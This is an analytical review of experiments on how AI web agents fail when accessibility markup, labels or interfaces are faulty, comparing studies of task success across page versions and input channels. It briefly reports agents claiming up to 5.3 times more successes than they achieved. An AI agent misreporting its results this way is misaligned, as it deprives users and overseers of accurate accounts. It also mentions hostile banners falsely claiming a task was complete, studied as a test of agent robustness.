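The agent clicks `ref_6` because the button's accessible name matches the instruction word for word. But the button's visible label is "Save for later", and the click adds the T-shirts to a wish list.

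Merj, a web consultancy, tested AI agents on saving a document on a page where the save and cancel buttons both had deliberately misleading ARIA labels (Zecchini, 2026, *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*). One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 of its runs, so its true rate of doing so on that page was very probably above 85%. This figure covers only the first click, so it doesn't show how often the agent noticed the mistake and went on to save the document.

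The test was one of 100 that Merj built before it moved on to live websites. Zecchini warns that the results hold only for particular versions of the agents, because an agent that failed a test in December might pass it a few months later. He also notes that site owners rarely learn of such failures, since agents don't complain as a person might when a button doesn't work. An agent that retries a form eleven times looks like a single persistent user in the visitor statistics.

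Automated audits have begun to catch this fault. Deque's testing engine now reports any control whose accessible name does not contain its visible label (Fiers, 2026, *Find Label in Name issues in every scan with Axe-core 4.14.0*), so it would flag both buttons in the T-shirt shop. A heart icon named "Add to cart" would still pass this check, because an icon has no visible text to compare.

### Missing information and false information

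Missing information tends to slow an agent down. An agent that finds two unnamed buttons can detect the gap and search the HTML, take a screenshot, or try one button and check the result. It may still fail, but often visibly, with a stalled task or a message to the user. False information gives an agent no reason to search. The agent with the swapped labels acts as confidently as it would on a correctly labeled page, and clicking the same name again leads to the same wrong button.

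Some missing information is just as misleading, because the agent fills the gap without noticing it. The agent made a wrong entry for the unlinked label because the order of the text suggested a plausible match. After the message vanished, it placed the order a second time because an unchanged page usually means that a click has failed.

Agents seem to cope better with errors that produce a message. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival game, found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They had more trouble with long sequences and small details when no error message prompted them. A survival game is very different from a web shop, but a shop that accepts a "2" in the print field also gives the agent no error message.

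An accessibility tree that was correct a moment earlier can also give an agent false information. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined 335 failures of agents that operate graphical interfaces. It traced 88 of them to evidence about the interface that was missing, out of date or unconnected to the element the agent was about to use. In some cases, a dialog had opened over the page but the agent's tool still reported the page underneath. The study attributes these failures to the agents' own tools, so they could also occur on a site with perfect markup.

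Desktop programs have the same problems. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool that lets agents operate Mac applications through their accessibility data. It reports that the data can be missing, incorrect, stale or too full of decorative, redundant or off-screen entries to use directly. Some controls have a role but no name, and some list an action that doesn't reliably change anything. When an agent scheduled a meeting in Zoom, the application exposed 468 elements once the date picker was open. The tool ranks the entries and gives the agent a short list, which saves space but may leave out an entry the agent needs later.

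When accessibility data is poor, TACTILE reads the text on the screen or uses the screen image instead. After each action, it checks whether anything changed. With this tool, OpenAI's Codex agent completed 55.3% of tasks in which the key controls had useful accessibility data, up from 45.2% without it. Where the data was missing or unreliable at critical steps, the rate rose from 27.8% to 33.3%. Bad data doesn't necessarily explain the second group's lower rates, because its tasks were different and may have been harder in other ways. However, Liu and colleagues note that some applications give no reliable feedback after an action, so the agent can't tell whether the action succeeded, failed or is still in progress.

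### How errors compound over a long task

Buying a T-shirt takes many steps, including searching, choosing, filling in an address and paying. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 36% of the time.

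Retries change this a great deal, provided the agent notices its failures. Suppose it notices a share d of its failed steps, tries each of those once more and is as likely to succeed as before. The reliability of a step then rises from p to p + (1 − p) × d × p. For a 20-step task, that gives:

| Reliability per step | No retries | Half of failures noticed and retried | All failures noticed and retried |
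|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |

A fault that makes an agent fail visibly may do little damage to a long task, while a rarer fault that goes unnoticed may do more. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt is harmless and that the next attempt is independent of it. The first assumption is wrong when an order confirmation vanishes, because retrying places a second order. A contradictory label violates the second, since the agent reads the same wrong name each time. One bad control can therefore make a task unreliable even if the rest of the site works well. If 19 steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 41% of the time.

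Errors are also not independent in practice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the formula as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law. If failures cluster in the same runs, more runs finish than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, an agent that is 95% reliable per step has all its failures in the same 5% of runs and completes the other 95%. On the web, failures would cluster if an agent failed repeatedly at the few shops with a broken size menu and rarely anywhere else.

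*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 completed chains of subtasks more often than its success rate on single subtasks would predict. The benchmark links up to 20 subtasks, which the agent carries out by calling a program's functions, without any web pages. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks individually, which would imply a success rate of about 35% over 20, but it completed 72.7% of the chains. Part of the gap arose because the grading skipped some intermediate checks in the chains, but the benchmark's analysis attributes the rest to real competence.

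Errors can also make later errors more likely, which reduces the chance of recovery. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that in about 33% of agents' failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop, earlier mistakes appear to have led to further ones, though it notes that judging individual steps is subjective. A programming test cited in *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs in the same software when each fix started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

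*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail at long tasks mainly because they rarely catch or reverse early mistakes, not because they make mistakes more often. Mistakes also become harder to reverse as the task goes on. An agent that notices it has chosen the wrong T-shirt size while still on the product page can correct it with a click or two, but after it has paid, someone has to return the shirt.

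## Do agents fail more often when a page's markup is worse?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave agents the same task on two versions of a page and compared the task success rate, the share of attempts that reach the required end state. Agents generally did worse on the worse version, but the gap ranged from zero to 65 percentage points, and most experimenters changed more than the markup.

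### The same control built nine ways

Most developers take some controls, such as menus, dialogs and date pickers, from a component library. Controls from two libraries can look alike on screen but differ in the DOM. Gao, the independent researcher behind the Affora design rules, built sixty controls in plain HTML and again in eight popular libraries, keeping the content and tasks the same. The agents tested on them ran on small and mid-tier models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra at a low reasoning setting.

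Agents using the mid-tier model completed 91% of the tasks in plain HTML and between 68% (MUI) and 87% (Tailwind) in the libraries. Many failures involved choices that appeared in the DOM only after a click, or roles and states that were hard to determine from the DOM. Others came from actions that changed little on the page.

Gao's detailed results cover nine of the sixty controls, with three attempts at each version. If the other controls were also tested three times per version, each percentage is based on 180 attempts. In that case, the gap between plain HTML and MUI is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between plain HTML and Tailwind.

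The difference between versions is concentrated in a few difficult controls. On the nine that Gao shows in detail, agents succeeded in 23 of 27 attempts with plain HTML and 7 of 27 with MUI. On the other 51, again assuming three attempts each, the success rates were about 92% with plain HTML and 76% with MUI. Agents always succeeded with the dialog and the long scrolling list in plain HTML, but never in MUI. They nearly always failed with sliders, succeeding in 3 of 27 attempts, only one of them in plain HTML.

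The libraries also differ in how their controls behave, so these scores don't measure accessibility errors alone. A menu, for example, can meet every accessibility rule and still keep its options out of the DOM until someone opens it. Adobe designed React Aria to produce accessible controls, yet agents completed only 76% of the tasks with it, compared with 86% for Bootstrap.

Gao also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the markup fixed and changing the appearance. Five controls appeared in sixteen visual themes and six layouts. Agents that read the DOM completed 99.5% of these tasks, the same as with the unstyled controls. Agents that worked from marked screenshots completed 92%, compared with 94% for the unstyled controls. Since the marks come from the DOM, this result is weak evidence about agents that receive a plain screenshot.

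### Which repairs helped

Gao also tested repairing faulty controls in two stages. Correcting the semantics raised the success rate from 43% to 67%, and then exposing the available choices and current state raised it to 90%.

In the T-shirt shop from the previous section, the first stage would turn the generic box that says "Add to cart" into a real button. The second would list the sizes without a click on the menu and add the number of items to the cart link. Only the first stage deals mainly with the kind of fault an accessibility audit looks for, and it produced about half of the total gain. Gao gives these results as percentages without the number of attempts, so their precision is hard to judge.

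Another comparison casts doubt on the simplest repair, adding ARIA attributes to a page and changing nothing else. Gao built interfaces in five subject areas, with the kinds of faults that Affora addresses, and tried several remedies. One combined ARIA with structured data, which describes the page's content in machine-readable form. Another was a separate instruction file that explains the site to agents. A third followed the approach of WebMCP, a proposed browser interface that lets a site offer agents named functions, so that an agent can call a function to add an item to the cart instead of looking for a button.

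| Remedy | Main set of tasks | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 60 (77%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| ARIA and structured data | 45 of 60 (75%) | 29 of 33 (88%) |
| Instruction file | 60 of 60 (100%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| Affora's rules | 60 of 60 (100%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |

Adding ARIA and structured data made no measurable difference. This agrees with Nitu and colleagues' test of newspaper advertisements, where a description in ARIA attributes alone worked every time with one model and never with another. Names and roles may still matter, since the agents already completed three quarters of the main tasks without the added metadata, and their remaining failures may have had causes it couldn't fix, such as options that stayed hidden.

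Affora's perfect score is less impressive because Gao chose tasks around faults that the rules were written to fix. Agents with the instruction file did almost as well without any change to the interface. Agents with WebMCP-style functions succeeded in all 55 attempts, but on a different set of actions, so their score can't be ranked against the others.

### Interfaces that Gao did not write

For a fairer test, Gao tried the rules on software that someone else wrote: two online shops that researchers use to test agents (Magento and WebShop) and four administrative applications. The table shows successful attempts for the main comparisons.

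| Interface | Change or type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magento | Rewriting components that were already sound | 7 of 40 (18%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Magento | Introducing a fault | 33 of 216 (15%) | 16 of 216 (7%) |
| Magento | Repairing that fault | 16 of 216 (7%) | 34 of 216 (16%) |
| WebShop | Applying the published rules | 9 of 117 (8%) | 9 of 117 (8%) |
| WebShop | Adding a rule for hidden radio buttons | 9 of 117 (8%) | 80 of 117 (68%) |
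| shadcn-admin | Target behind a label that doesn't suggest it | 16 of 71 (23%) | 46 of 72 (64%) |
| shadcn-admin | Target behind a label that suggests it | 70 of 89 (79%) | 66 of 89 (74%) |
| shadcn-admin | Target already visible | 82 of 88 (93%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| MUI dashboard | All tasks | 95 of 120 (79%) | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| Atomic CRM | All tasks | 71 of 98 (72%) | 70 of 99 (71%) |

The rules helped only where a page had a fault they covered. Rewriting components that had no faults on Magento changed nothing, and neither the MUI dashboard nor Atomic CRM gained noticeably. This makes the improvements elsewhere more believable, because if every rewrite by Gao had raised the scores, the cause might have been something incidental, such as shorter pages.

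The Magento fault is the cleanest evidence in the study. Gao introduced a single kind of fault into a working shop, which halved the agents' success rate, and repairing it restored the original rate. Results showed no systematic change across 287 pairs of attempts at tasks that didn't involve the faulty component. However, agents completed only 15% of the tasks even on the intact page. Because most attempts failed for other reasons, the drop of 8 percentage points may understate how much the same fault would hurt an agent that normally succeeds.

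The largest change was on WebShop, which uses hidden radio buttons (controls for picking one option from several) that Affora's published rules did not cover. After Gao added a rule for them, completion rose from 8% to 68%, so a single common coding habit can block an agent from most of a shop's tasks. But Gao wrote the rule after seeing agents fail on this site, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would work on others.

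The gain on shadcn-admin has more to do with design than with faulty code. An administrator's setting might sit in a menu called "More", which is a valid name but doesn't help anyone find the setting. A sighted person would have to open the menu too. When the rewritten page made such items easier to find, agents completed 64% of the tasks instead of 23%. The rewrite did not improve their results when the item was already in view.

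Gao also counted the actions agents took to complete a longer task, which was to publish a software release. Agents needed 21% to 40% fewer actions on the Affora version, depending on the model and the observation channel. These figures come from only one or two pairs of successful attempts in each condition. Gao wrote the interface for this task, as for most of the study's comparisons, and one person designed the rules, the agent program and the tests.

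### A shop rebuilt for agents

Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, reported a large effect on a complete website. They built two versions of a shop with the same products, prices, stock and checkout. One was an ordinary site, and the other, which they called agent-ready, followed their own guidelines. Agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast each attempted five tasks ten times on both versions, for 300 attempts in all. The agents used Browser Use, the same framework as in the advertising experiment.

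Two people graded every attempt as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The agents passed 74 of 150 attempts on the ordinary site (49%) and 134 of 150 on the agent-ready one (89%). They also took fewer steps on the agent-ready site, an average of 6.5 compared with 9.3 on the ordinary one.

The agent-ready site had more than better labels, so an agent could have done better there because it found the right button or because the answer was available in a more convenient form. More elements had ARIA labels and identifiers, but buttons also carried product numbers and stock levels in their code. The ordinary site kept some product data inside its scripts, while the agent-ready site provided it separately as JSON, a simple text format for data. Elnaffar and Rashidi also added pages of supporting evidence, dates showing how current the information was, and clearer descriptions of what each product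 was for.

The results for each task suggest that the second explanation matters a great deal. The numbers below are passes out of 30, calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Main difficulty | Ordinary site | Agent-ready site | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock and shopping cart | 22 | 29 | 7 |
| 2 | Extracting product details | 7 | 30 | 23 |
| 3 | Comparing products | 5 | 28 | 23 |
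| 4 | Choosing under several constraints | 18 | 23 | 5 |
| 5 | Store policies | 22 | 24 | 2 |

Tasks 2 and 3 account for 46 of the 60 extra passes, or 77%. Both depend on collecting complete product information, which the JSON data and the added descriptions make easier. On the other three tasks combined, the pass rate rose from 69% to 84%. Task 1 is the most informative about markup because the agent had to use the shopping cart as well as read. Its pass rate rose from 73% to 97%, though the new stock fields may also have helped.

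The size of the gap also depends on how partial successes are graded. On the ordinary site, 43 attempts were partial successes, in which the agent typically found the right page or product but left out some of the information. Counting these as successes narrows the gap from 40 percentage points to 13 (78% against 91%). For Grok 4 Fast, the best of the three models, the gap narrows to 4 points (92% against 96%), so that model usually got the main thing right even on the ordinary site.

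The 300 attempts are also weaker evidence than they seem. They cover only 15 combinations of model and task, all on one shop. Elnaffar and Rashidi set the models' temperature to 0, which makes output as repeatable as possible, so ten attempts by one model at one task are likely to be much alike. They call the experiment a proof of concept and ask for studies that add or remove one feature at a time.

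### AudioEye's 68 per cent

AudioEye, the accessibility company whose audit of interior pages appeared earlier, tested the effect of accessibility errors more directly. It ran 1,560 agent attempts across six websites, according to *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?*, a newsletter article by A11y explained (2026). On the site with the most accessibility issues, agents completed 31% of their tasks before AudioEye's repairs and 96% afterwards.

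The drop of up to 68% in AudioEye's headline is relative. It is the gap of 65 percentage points divided by the repaired site's rate of 96%, or (96 − 31) / 96 = 0.68. The two figures are close because the starting rate is so high. A fall from 6% to 2% would be a relative drop of 67% but a gap of only 4 points.

The words "up to" matter more than the choice of measure, because they mean that 65 points is the largest drop among six websites, presumably on the site with the most issues. The newsletter gives no results for the other five. If the repairs made no difference on those, and every site had the same number of attempts, the average gain would be about 11 points. If all six sites gained as much as the worst one, the average would be 65. A site owner whose home page has the usual fifty or so detectable errors can't tell from the headline which figure is closer to their own case.

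However, a 65-point gap is too large to be sampling error unless AudioEye made only a handful of attempts on that site. It is also about as large as the improvement Gao got on WebShop by repairing one pattern. Both results fit the idea that an agent's success can depend on a few controls that every task needs.

A11y explained notes that this is research by a vendor, not an independent academic trial. AudioEye sells repairs of the kind it tested. The newsletter's summary doesn't name the models or the individual faults, so readers can't tell whether a missing label, a keyboard problem or something else hindered the agents.

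### How much do other changes matter?

If agents are sensitive to many kinds of page changes, a difference in their performance between two versions of a page may have little to do with accessibility. Three experiments that tested other kinds of changes provide context for the results above.

In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built versions of a word processor with the same 63 functions but different visible designs. They tested three agents that work from screenshots. Two ran on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the third combined GPT-5.4-mini with a small model that locates targets on the screen.

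The researchers started from a design that followed standard usability advice for people, then made four kinds of change. They made the program's state easier to see, for example with larger buttons and with text labels instead of labels that appear only when the mouse is over an icon. They kept the layout and controls consistent, and replaced dragging with explicit controls for moving and rotating a picture. They provided a clear way forward and back at each step. They also added documentation for agents, with step-by-step procedures.

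Each change alone raised the success rate by 10 to 35 percentage points. With all four changes, the three agents' success rates rose from 13% to 59%, 12% to 54% and 21% to 61%. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that depended on the parts of the interface they changed, so these gains wouldn't carry over to every task in a word processor. Four volunteers who compared screenshots of the two designs mostly rated them equally good, but judging screenshots is a weak test of usability.

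None of these changes repaired faulty markup, but the combined gains are as large as the one in Elnaffar and Rashidi's shop. The result also appears to conflict with Gao's finding that appearance hardly matters, probably because the agents received different inputs. Gao's agents didn't have to work out what could be clicked, because they got a list of the controls or a screenshot with each control marked. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested had to work it out from an unmarked screenshot.

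Changes that most people would consider trivial can affect agents. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents on fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in six small applications. It varied the colour theme, font and text without changing what the applications did. Over more than 10,000 attempts, the average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL, ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another. Larger models' results varied less overall but still varied widely on individual tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, sent a message successfully in 75% of attempts in the best version and 20% in the worst.

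Some of these variations were deliberately hostile, such as a banner claiming that the task was already complete. Others were ordinary, such as a dark theme, which made UI-TARS, an agent that works only from screenshots, perform worse, and a German version, which hurt some models and helped others. An experimenter who repairs a page's markup and tidies its wording at the same time could easily credit the wrong change. The extra product descriptions in Elnaffar and Rashidi's shop create the same problem.

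The third experiment did degrade the DOM, and the effect was much smaller than in the others. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and made six disturbed versions of each. In one version they cluttered the DOM by splitting up text, altering attributes and adding hidden or decoy elements. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, received both the HTML and screenshots. The average share of a task's checkpoints that they passed fell from about 54% on the clean sites to 50% on the cluttered ones.

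Every model scored 2 to 6 points lower on the cluttered version. Computer science students passed every checkpoint on both versions, so the tasks were still possible. The clutter resembles what Bai and colleagues describe as common practice on real sites, including measures against automated copying. It differs from accessibility errors because the researchers didn't systematically remove button names or form field labels. The agents could also fall back on screenshots, unlike an agent that reads only the accessibility tree.

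Changing how the page behaved lowered scores far more. When some buttons needed a double click and nothing on the page said so, the average score fell to 26%. A notice explaining the new rule raised it only to 31%. The score fell to 46% when clicks and typing failed at random, and to 43% with pop-ups. Agents coped fairly well with untidy code as long as the controls worked as expected. This matches the results from the T-shirt shop, where false information did the most harm.

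### What a decisive study would need

Together, these experiments make it very likely that some markup faults cause agents to fail, but they don't show which faults are responsible or how often this happens on ordinary websites. A study would have to meet five conditions to settle these questions, and none of the experiments above meets all five.

A study to answer this question would use real websites, or exact copies of them. Sites built for an experiment have the faults the experimenter thought of, often on the controls the task requires. Merj's mislabelled save and cancel buttons show that such a fault can mislead an agent every time, but they don't show how many sites have one. On a real page, many errors are on elements the agent doesn't need for its task. The study should therefore sample sites across the range of error counts, pick the tasks before anyone looks at the markup, and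 publish the result for every site.

It would also change one type of fault at a time. The researchers could copy a site, repair only the missing form labels and rerun the tasks, then restore those faults and repair only the empty buttons, and so on. A last version with all the repairs would show whether faults do more harm in combination. The text, layout and amount of information would have to stay the same throughout. Gao's Magento test did this for one fault, and Liu and colleagues did it for visible design.

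This requires a manageable number of attempts. Suppose agents succeed 90% of the time on a clean page and 85% of the time when the page has a fault. A study needs roughly 700 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing one clean version and six versions with one fault each would take about 4,900 attempts, half as many as Ullrich and colleagues ran. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so they would have to be spread over many sites and tasks, because 700 attempts at one checkout would mainly measure how agents perform at that checkout.

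The third condition is current models, run through the products people use. Gao tested no frontier models, and Elnaffar and Rashidi's three were already old when their results appeared in July 2026. A better model may infer what a nameless button does from the search box next to it, but a false label may still mislead it. Testing each model with the accessibility tree alone, with screenshots alone and with both would show which faults an agent can get around by looking at the page.

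Researchers should also check the website's final state themselves rather than rely on the agent's report. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved when the rules for clicking had changed. A study that relied on agents' reports could therefore miss the failures that a faulty page causes.

Finally, the team should have no stake in the answer. AudioEye sells repairs, while Gao and the agent-ready shop study each tested their own guidelines against weaker versions they had built themselves. This doesn't imply bad faith, but anyone in that position makes many small decisions about what counts as a typical site or a fair task. One group could choose the sites and tasks, and a second could make the repairs without knowing which tasks the agents would attempt.

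## Can agents that work from screenshots do without good markup?

An agent that works from screenshots can avoid five of the six faults in the T-shirt shop. A screenshot shows the cart and heart icons, although neither button has a name in the accessibility tree. A generic box styled as a button looks the same as a real one. Each label appears beside its field, and the size menu is visibly open even when `aria-expanded` is still `false`. The swapped ARIA labels don't appear on the screen. The vanishing confirmation message still causes trouble, because a screenshot taken too late won't show it either.

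There are also broader reasons to favor screenshots. Developers design pages to be seen, so they are more likely to notice a broken visible button than a fault in the accessibility tree, which can go unnoticed for years. Agents can also use screenshots without the site's cooperation. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as designed to navigate software much as a person does, which spares developers from building a separate integration for every application. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the model can fill out forms and move through web pages "often at superhuman speed".

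Visual skill is also improving quickly. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can point to the right spot in high-resolution screenshots of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for the new model and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best, which means the share of misses fell by about two thirds. If agents keep improving at this rate, they might soon no longer need the accessibility tree.

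### The same tasks through four channels

The best way to test this idea is to keep the page fixed and change what the agent receives. Guan and colleagues did this with ComponentBench, a set of 2,910 short tasks. It covers 97 types of common page controls, from checkboxes to date pickers and code editors, with 30 tasks for each.

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task specifications and Claude Code built the pages, nearly all of them with three popular component libraries (Ant Design, MUI and Mantine). A person then completed every task twice to confirm that it worked. The better attempt at each task took an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds.

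In one task, the page shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to show late payments in euros, then click that table's Apply button. A program checks the final state. An agent fails if it filters the Orders table, or picks the right filters but doesn't click Apply. Agents had up to 20 steps per task.

Six models attempted all the tasks through four channels. In the tree channel, the model received a screenshot and the text of the accessibility tree, and identified targets by reference. The second channel supplied only a marked screenshot, and the third only a plain one. The fourth was Browser Use, the framework from the advertising and shop experiments, which supplied a screenshot and DOM text and allowed up to four actions per step. A seventh model, UI-TARS, works only from plain screenshots and ran with its own software.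 The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Plain screenshot | Marked screenshot | Tree and screenshot | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 | 54.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
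| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 12.6 | – | – | – |

Averaged over the six models, the success rate was 81% with the tree and 68% with a plain screenshot, but the difference varied widely between models. GPT-5 mini's success rate fell by 34 percentage points without the tree, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly.

OpenAI's two small models, GPT-5 mini (2025) and GPT-5.4 mini (2026), give the best support for the idea that better vision can replace the tree. The newer model scored 28 points higher than the older one on plain screenshots and 4 points lower with the tree, so the tree's lead over screenshots shrank from 34 points to 2.

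On cluttered pages, however, even GPT-5.4 did better with the tree. Guan and colleagues rated each page for clutter. On pages with none, GPT-5.4 completed 86.1% of tasks from plain screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. On pages with medium clutter, it completed 72.6% from plain screenshots and 82.3% with the tree. Across all the models, medium clutter lowered the success rate by 14.3 points with plain screenshots and by 0.2 points with the tree. Tight spacing between elements lowered it by 13.6 points with plain screenshots and by 4.5 points with the tree.

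The cluttered pages had different tasks from the clean ones, so they may have been harder for other reasons. But the tree results barely changed, which suggests that clutter itself was the main problem. About 60% of the benchmark's pages have no clutter, while real pages are often crowded, so the overall averages probably overstate how well plain screenshots would work on an ordinary shopping site.

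The gap was also wider on harder tasks. Agents did about 5 points better with the tree than with plain screenshots on the easiest tasks, and 22 points better on the hardest. Guan and colleagues built a separate set of 912 hard tasks, on which Gemini 3 Flash completed 84.5% with Browser Use and 60.9% from plain screenshots. That is a gap of 23.6 points, compared with 10 on the full benchmark.

### What the gap between channels measures

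Agents in the tree channel also received a screenshot, so these figures show how much a tree adds for an agent that can already see the page, not how an agent would do with the tree alone.

The input also changes how an agent acts. With a plain screenshot, it has to recognise the right control and give its exact position, while with the tree it only has to name a reference. Screenshots marked with numbered boxes help to separate recognising a control from locating it. GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 48.9% to 78.5% when it could answer with a box number, and was only slightly higher, at 83.1%, with the tree's text instead of the boxes, so its main weakness was evidently locating controls. For Qwen3-VL, the boxes added 4 points and the tree added 27, so that model benefited mostly from the text.

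The boxes come from the DOM, so a model that interprets screenshots well but points inaccurately still depends on markup. GPT-5.4 scored 7 points lower with the boxes than with a plain screenshot, which Guan and colleagues attribute to visual clutter and the extra step of translating what the model sees into a number.

ComponentBench's pages came from mature component libraries, which supply names, roles and states for most controls, and the task-creation instructions prohibited tricks such as invisible elements. The benchmark therefore measures the benefit of a fairly good accessibility tree. On a page full of unnamed buttons, the tree would help less, while an agent working from plain screenshots would be unaffected.

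The results may also understate what agents can do with plain screenshots. Guan and colleagues ran the GPT models through OpenAI's general interface instead of its computer-use tool, and the screenshots didn't show the mouse pointer.

Each task in the study was rated, when it was written, for "semantic observability", or how readily an agent can make out what a control means. The correlation between this rating and the failure rate could easily mislead. It was only 0.13, so the rating accounts for less than 2% of the variation in failure rate between tasks. The rating for how precisely the agent had to move had a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about 19%.

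Names and roles may still matter. If nearly every control has a proper name and role, differences in markup can't explain much of the variation in failures. The rating also predicted failure better with plain screenshots (0.17) than with the tree (0.08), which would be less likely if it measured markup quality.

### Where structure does not help

How much the tree helps depends heavily on the component. The next table gives average success rates for the six models in some of the benchmark's 14 component families.

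| Family | Plain screenshot | Marked screenshot | Tree and screenshot | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop | 57.4 | 31.8 | 72.1 | 29.7 |
| Sliders, meters and colour pickers | 56.2 | 53.9 | 53.8 | 74.0 |
| Text and code editors | 46.4 | 49.7 | 67.8 | 83.6 |
| Date and time | 59.4 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| Checkboxes, switches and similar | 79.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 97.2 |
| Buttons, links and navigation | 83.1 | 89.9 | 96.1 | 97.3 |

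Agents gained nothing from the accessibility tree on sliders and related controls. The tree can show that a slider is at 15, but the agent still has to move it. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter to 42% from a plain screenshot. It found the right meter immediately, but the bar was only about 100 pixels long, and the agent kept dragging it too far or not far enough until it ran out of steps with the meter at around 28%.

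Reading a page's structure isn't much use if the agent can't perform the action. On drag and drop, agents did best with the tree (72%) and worst with Browser Use (30%), although both gave them structured information. Guan and colleagues explain that Browser Use acts on DOM elements and can't reproduce a real drag on, for example, a board of task cards. Agents also did poorly with marked screenshots, perhaps because the marking program didn't recognise the draggable cards as controls.

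Many of these tasks are easy for people. Resizing a table column takes a person fewer than two steps on average, but agents managed it in only 24% of attempts across all channels. They succeeded with 38% of the dividers between two parts of a window and 40% of the two-handled sliders. Markup can matter even for these tasks, because success with the dividers depended partly on whether the agent's channel showed the divider as a control.

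The browser's own drop-down menu, the HTML `select` element, was also among the hardest components, with a success rate of 53%, even though its markup is about as good as a menu's can be. A likely reason is that browsers often draw the open list outside the page, so a screenshot of the page doesn't capture it.

To find out why agents failed, Guan and colleagues used a program to classify 8,864 failed attempts by the type of component and the actions the agent had taken. The attempts came from five models using the tree, marked-screenshot and plain-screenshot channels.

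| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Couldn't set a slider or similar control to the required value | 20.2% |
| Lost an open menu, editing mode or selection before finishing | 19.9% |
| Didn't save or confirm the choice | 11.6% |
| Chose the wrong target, or the wrong one of several similar controls | 11.2% |
| Repeated actions without progress, with no clearer cause | 11.2% |
| Didn't know the procedure for that component | 9.6% |
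| Couldn't carry out a drag | 4.3% |
| Entered the wrong value | 3.6% |
| Other or unclear | 8.4% |

The exact shares are uncertain because the program first assumed a cause based on the component, for example that a failure on a slider was probably a problem of setting the value, and changed it only if the agent's actions suggested something else. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.4 read the records of 2,752 failed attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and attributed 32% of them to a wrong target. Its categories didn't include trouble setting a value, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Both analyses still suggest that agents can fail in many ways on pages with good markup.

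Some of these failures would be hard to prevent with either better markup or better vision. In one attempt, GPT-5 mini was supposed to drag the role "Editor" from one list to another, but it grabbed the row above and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" too, but never moved "Admin" back.

### How appearance changes what agents do

An agent that relies on vision depends on an interface's appearance instead of its markup. The effects of appearance can be unpredictable, as Ullrich and colleagues found when they restyled and reworded the six small applications in OpenApps. The dark theme worsened UI-TARS's results, possibly because it lowered contrast, and made the agent repeat sequences of actions nearly twice as often as in other versions. Higher-resolution screenshots usually improved its results, but made them much worse with the dark theme.

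Agents that received the accessibility tree as well as a screenshot were still affected by changes to the applications. Kimi-VL received both, yet its success rate varied widely between versions, and it did worst when the applications were in German or contained hostile text. Changes in wording appear in both the screenshot and the tree, so an agent can't avoid them by switching between the two. By contrast, Gao's visual themes had almost no effect on agents that read the DOM.

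Styling can also influence which of several acceptable items an agent picks. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved copies of pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, and changed only the styling of one item on each page, such as a laptop or a hotel. They ran each of the 48 variants 50 times with each of four agents that click by coordinates.

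A strongly coloured background raised the share of attempts in which agents clicked the item by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Agents also clicked the item more often when it was larger and less often when it was further down the page. OpenAI's agent clicked the item in 36% of attempts when it was unmodified, 50% when it had an orange background and 6% when it was in a sidebar. Blurring the whole item made agents less likely to choose it, but blurring only its picture rarely did, so they apparently relied on the text.

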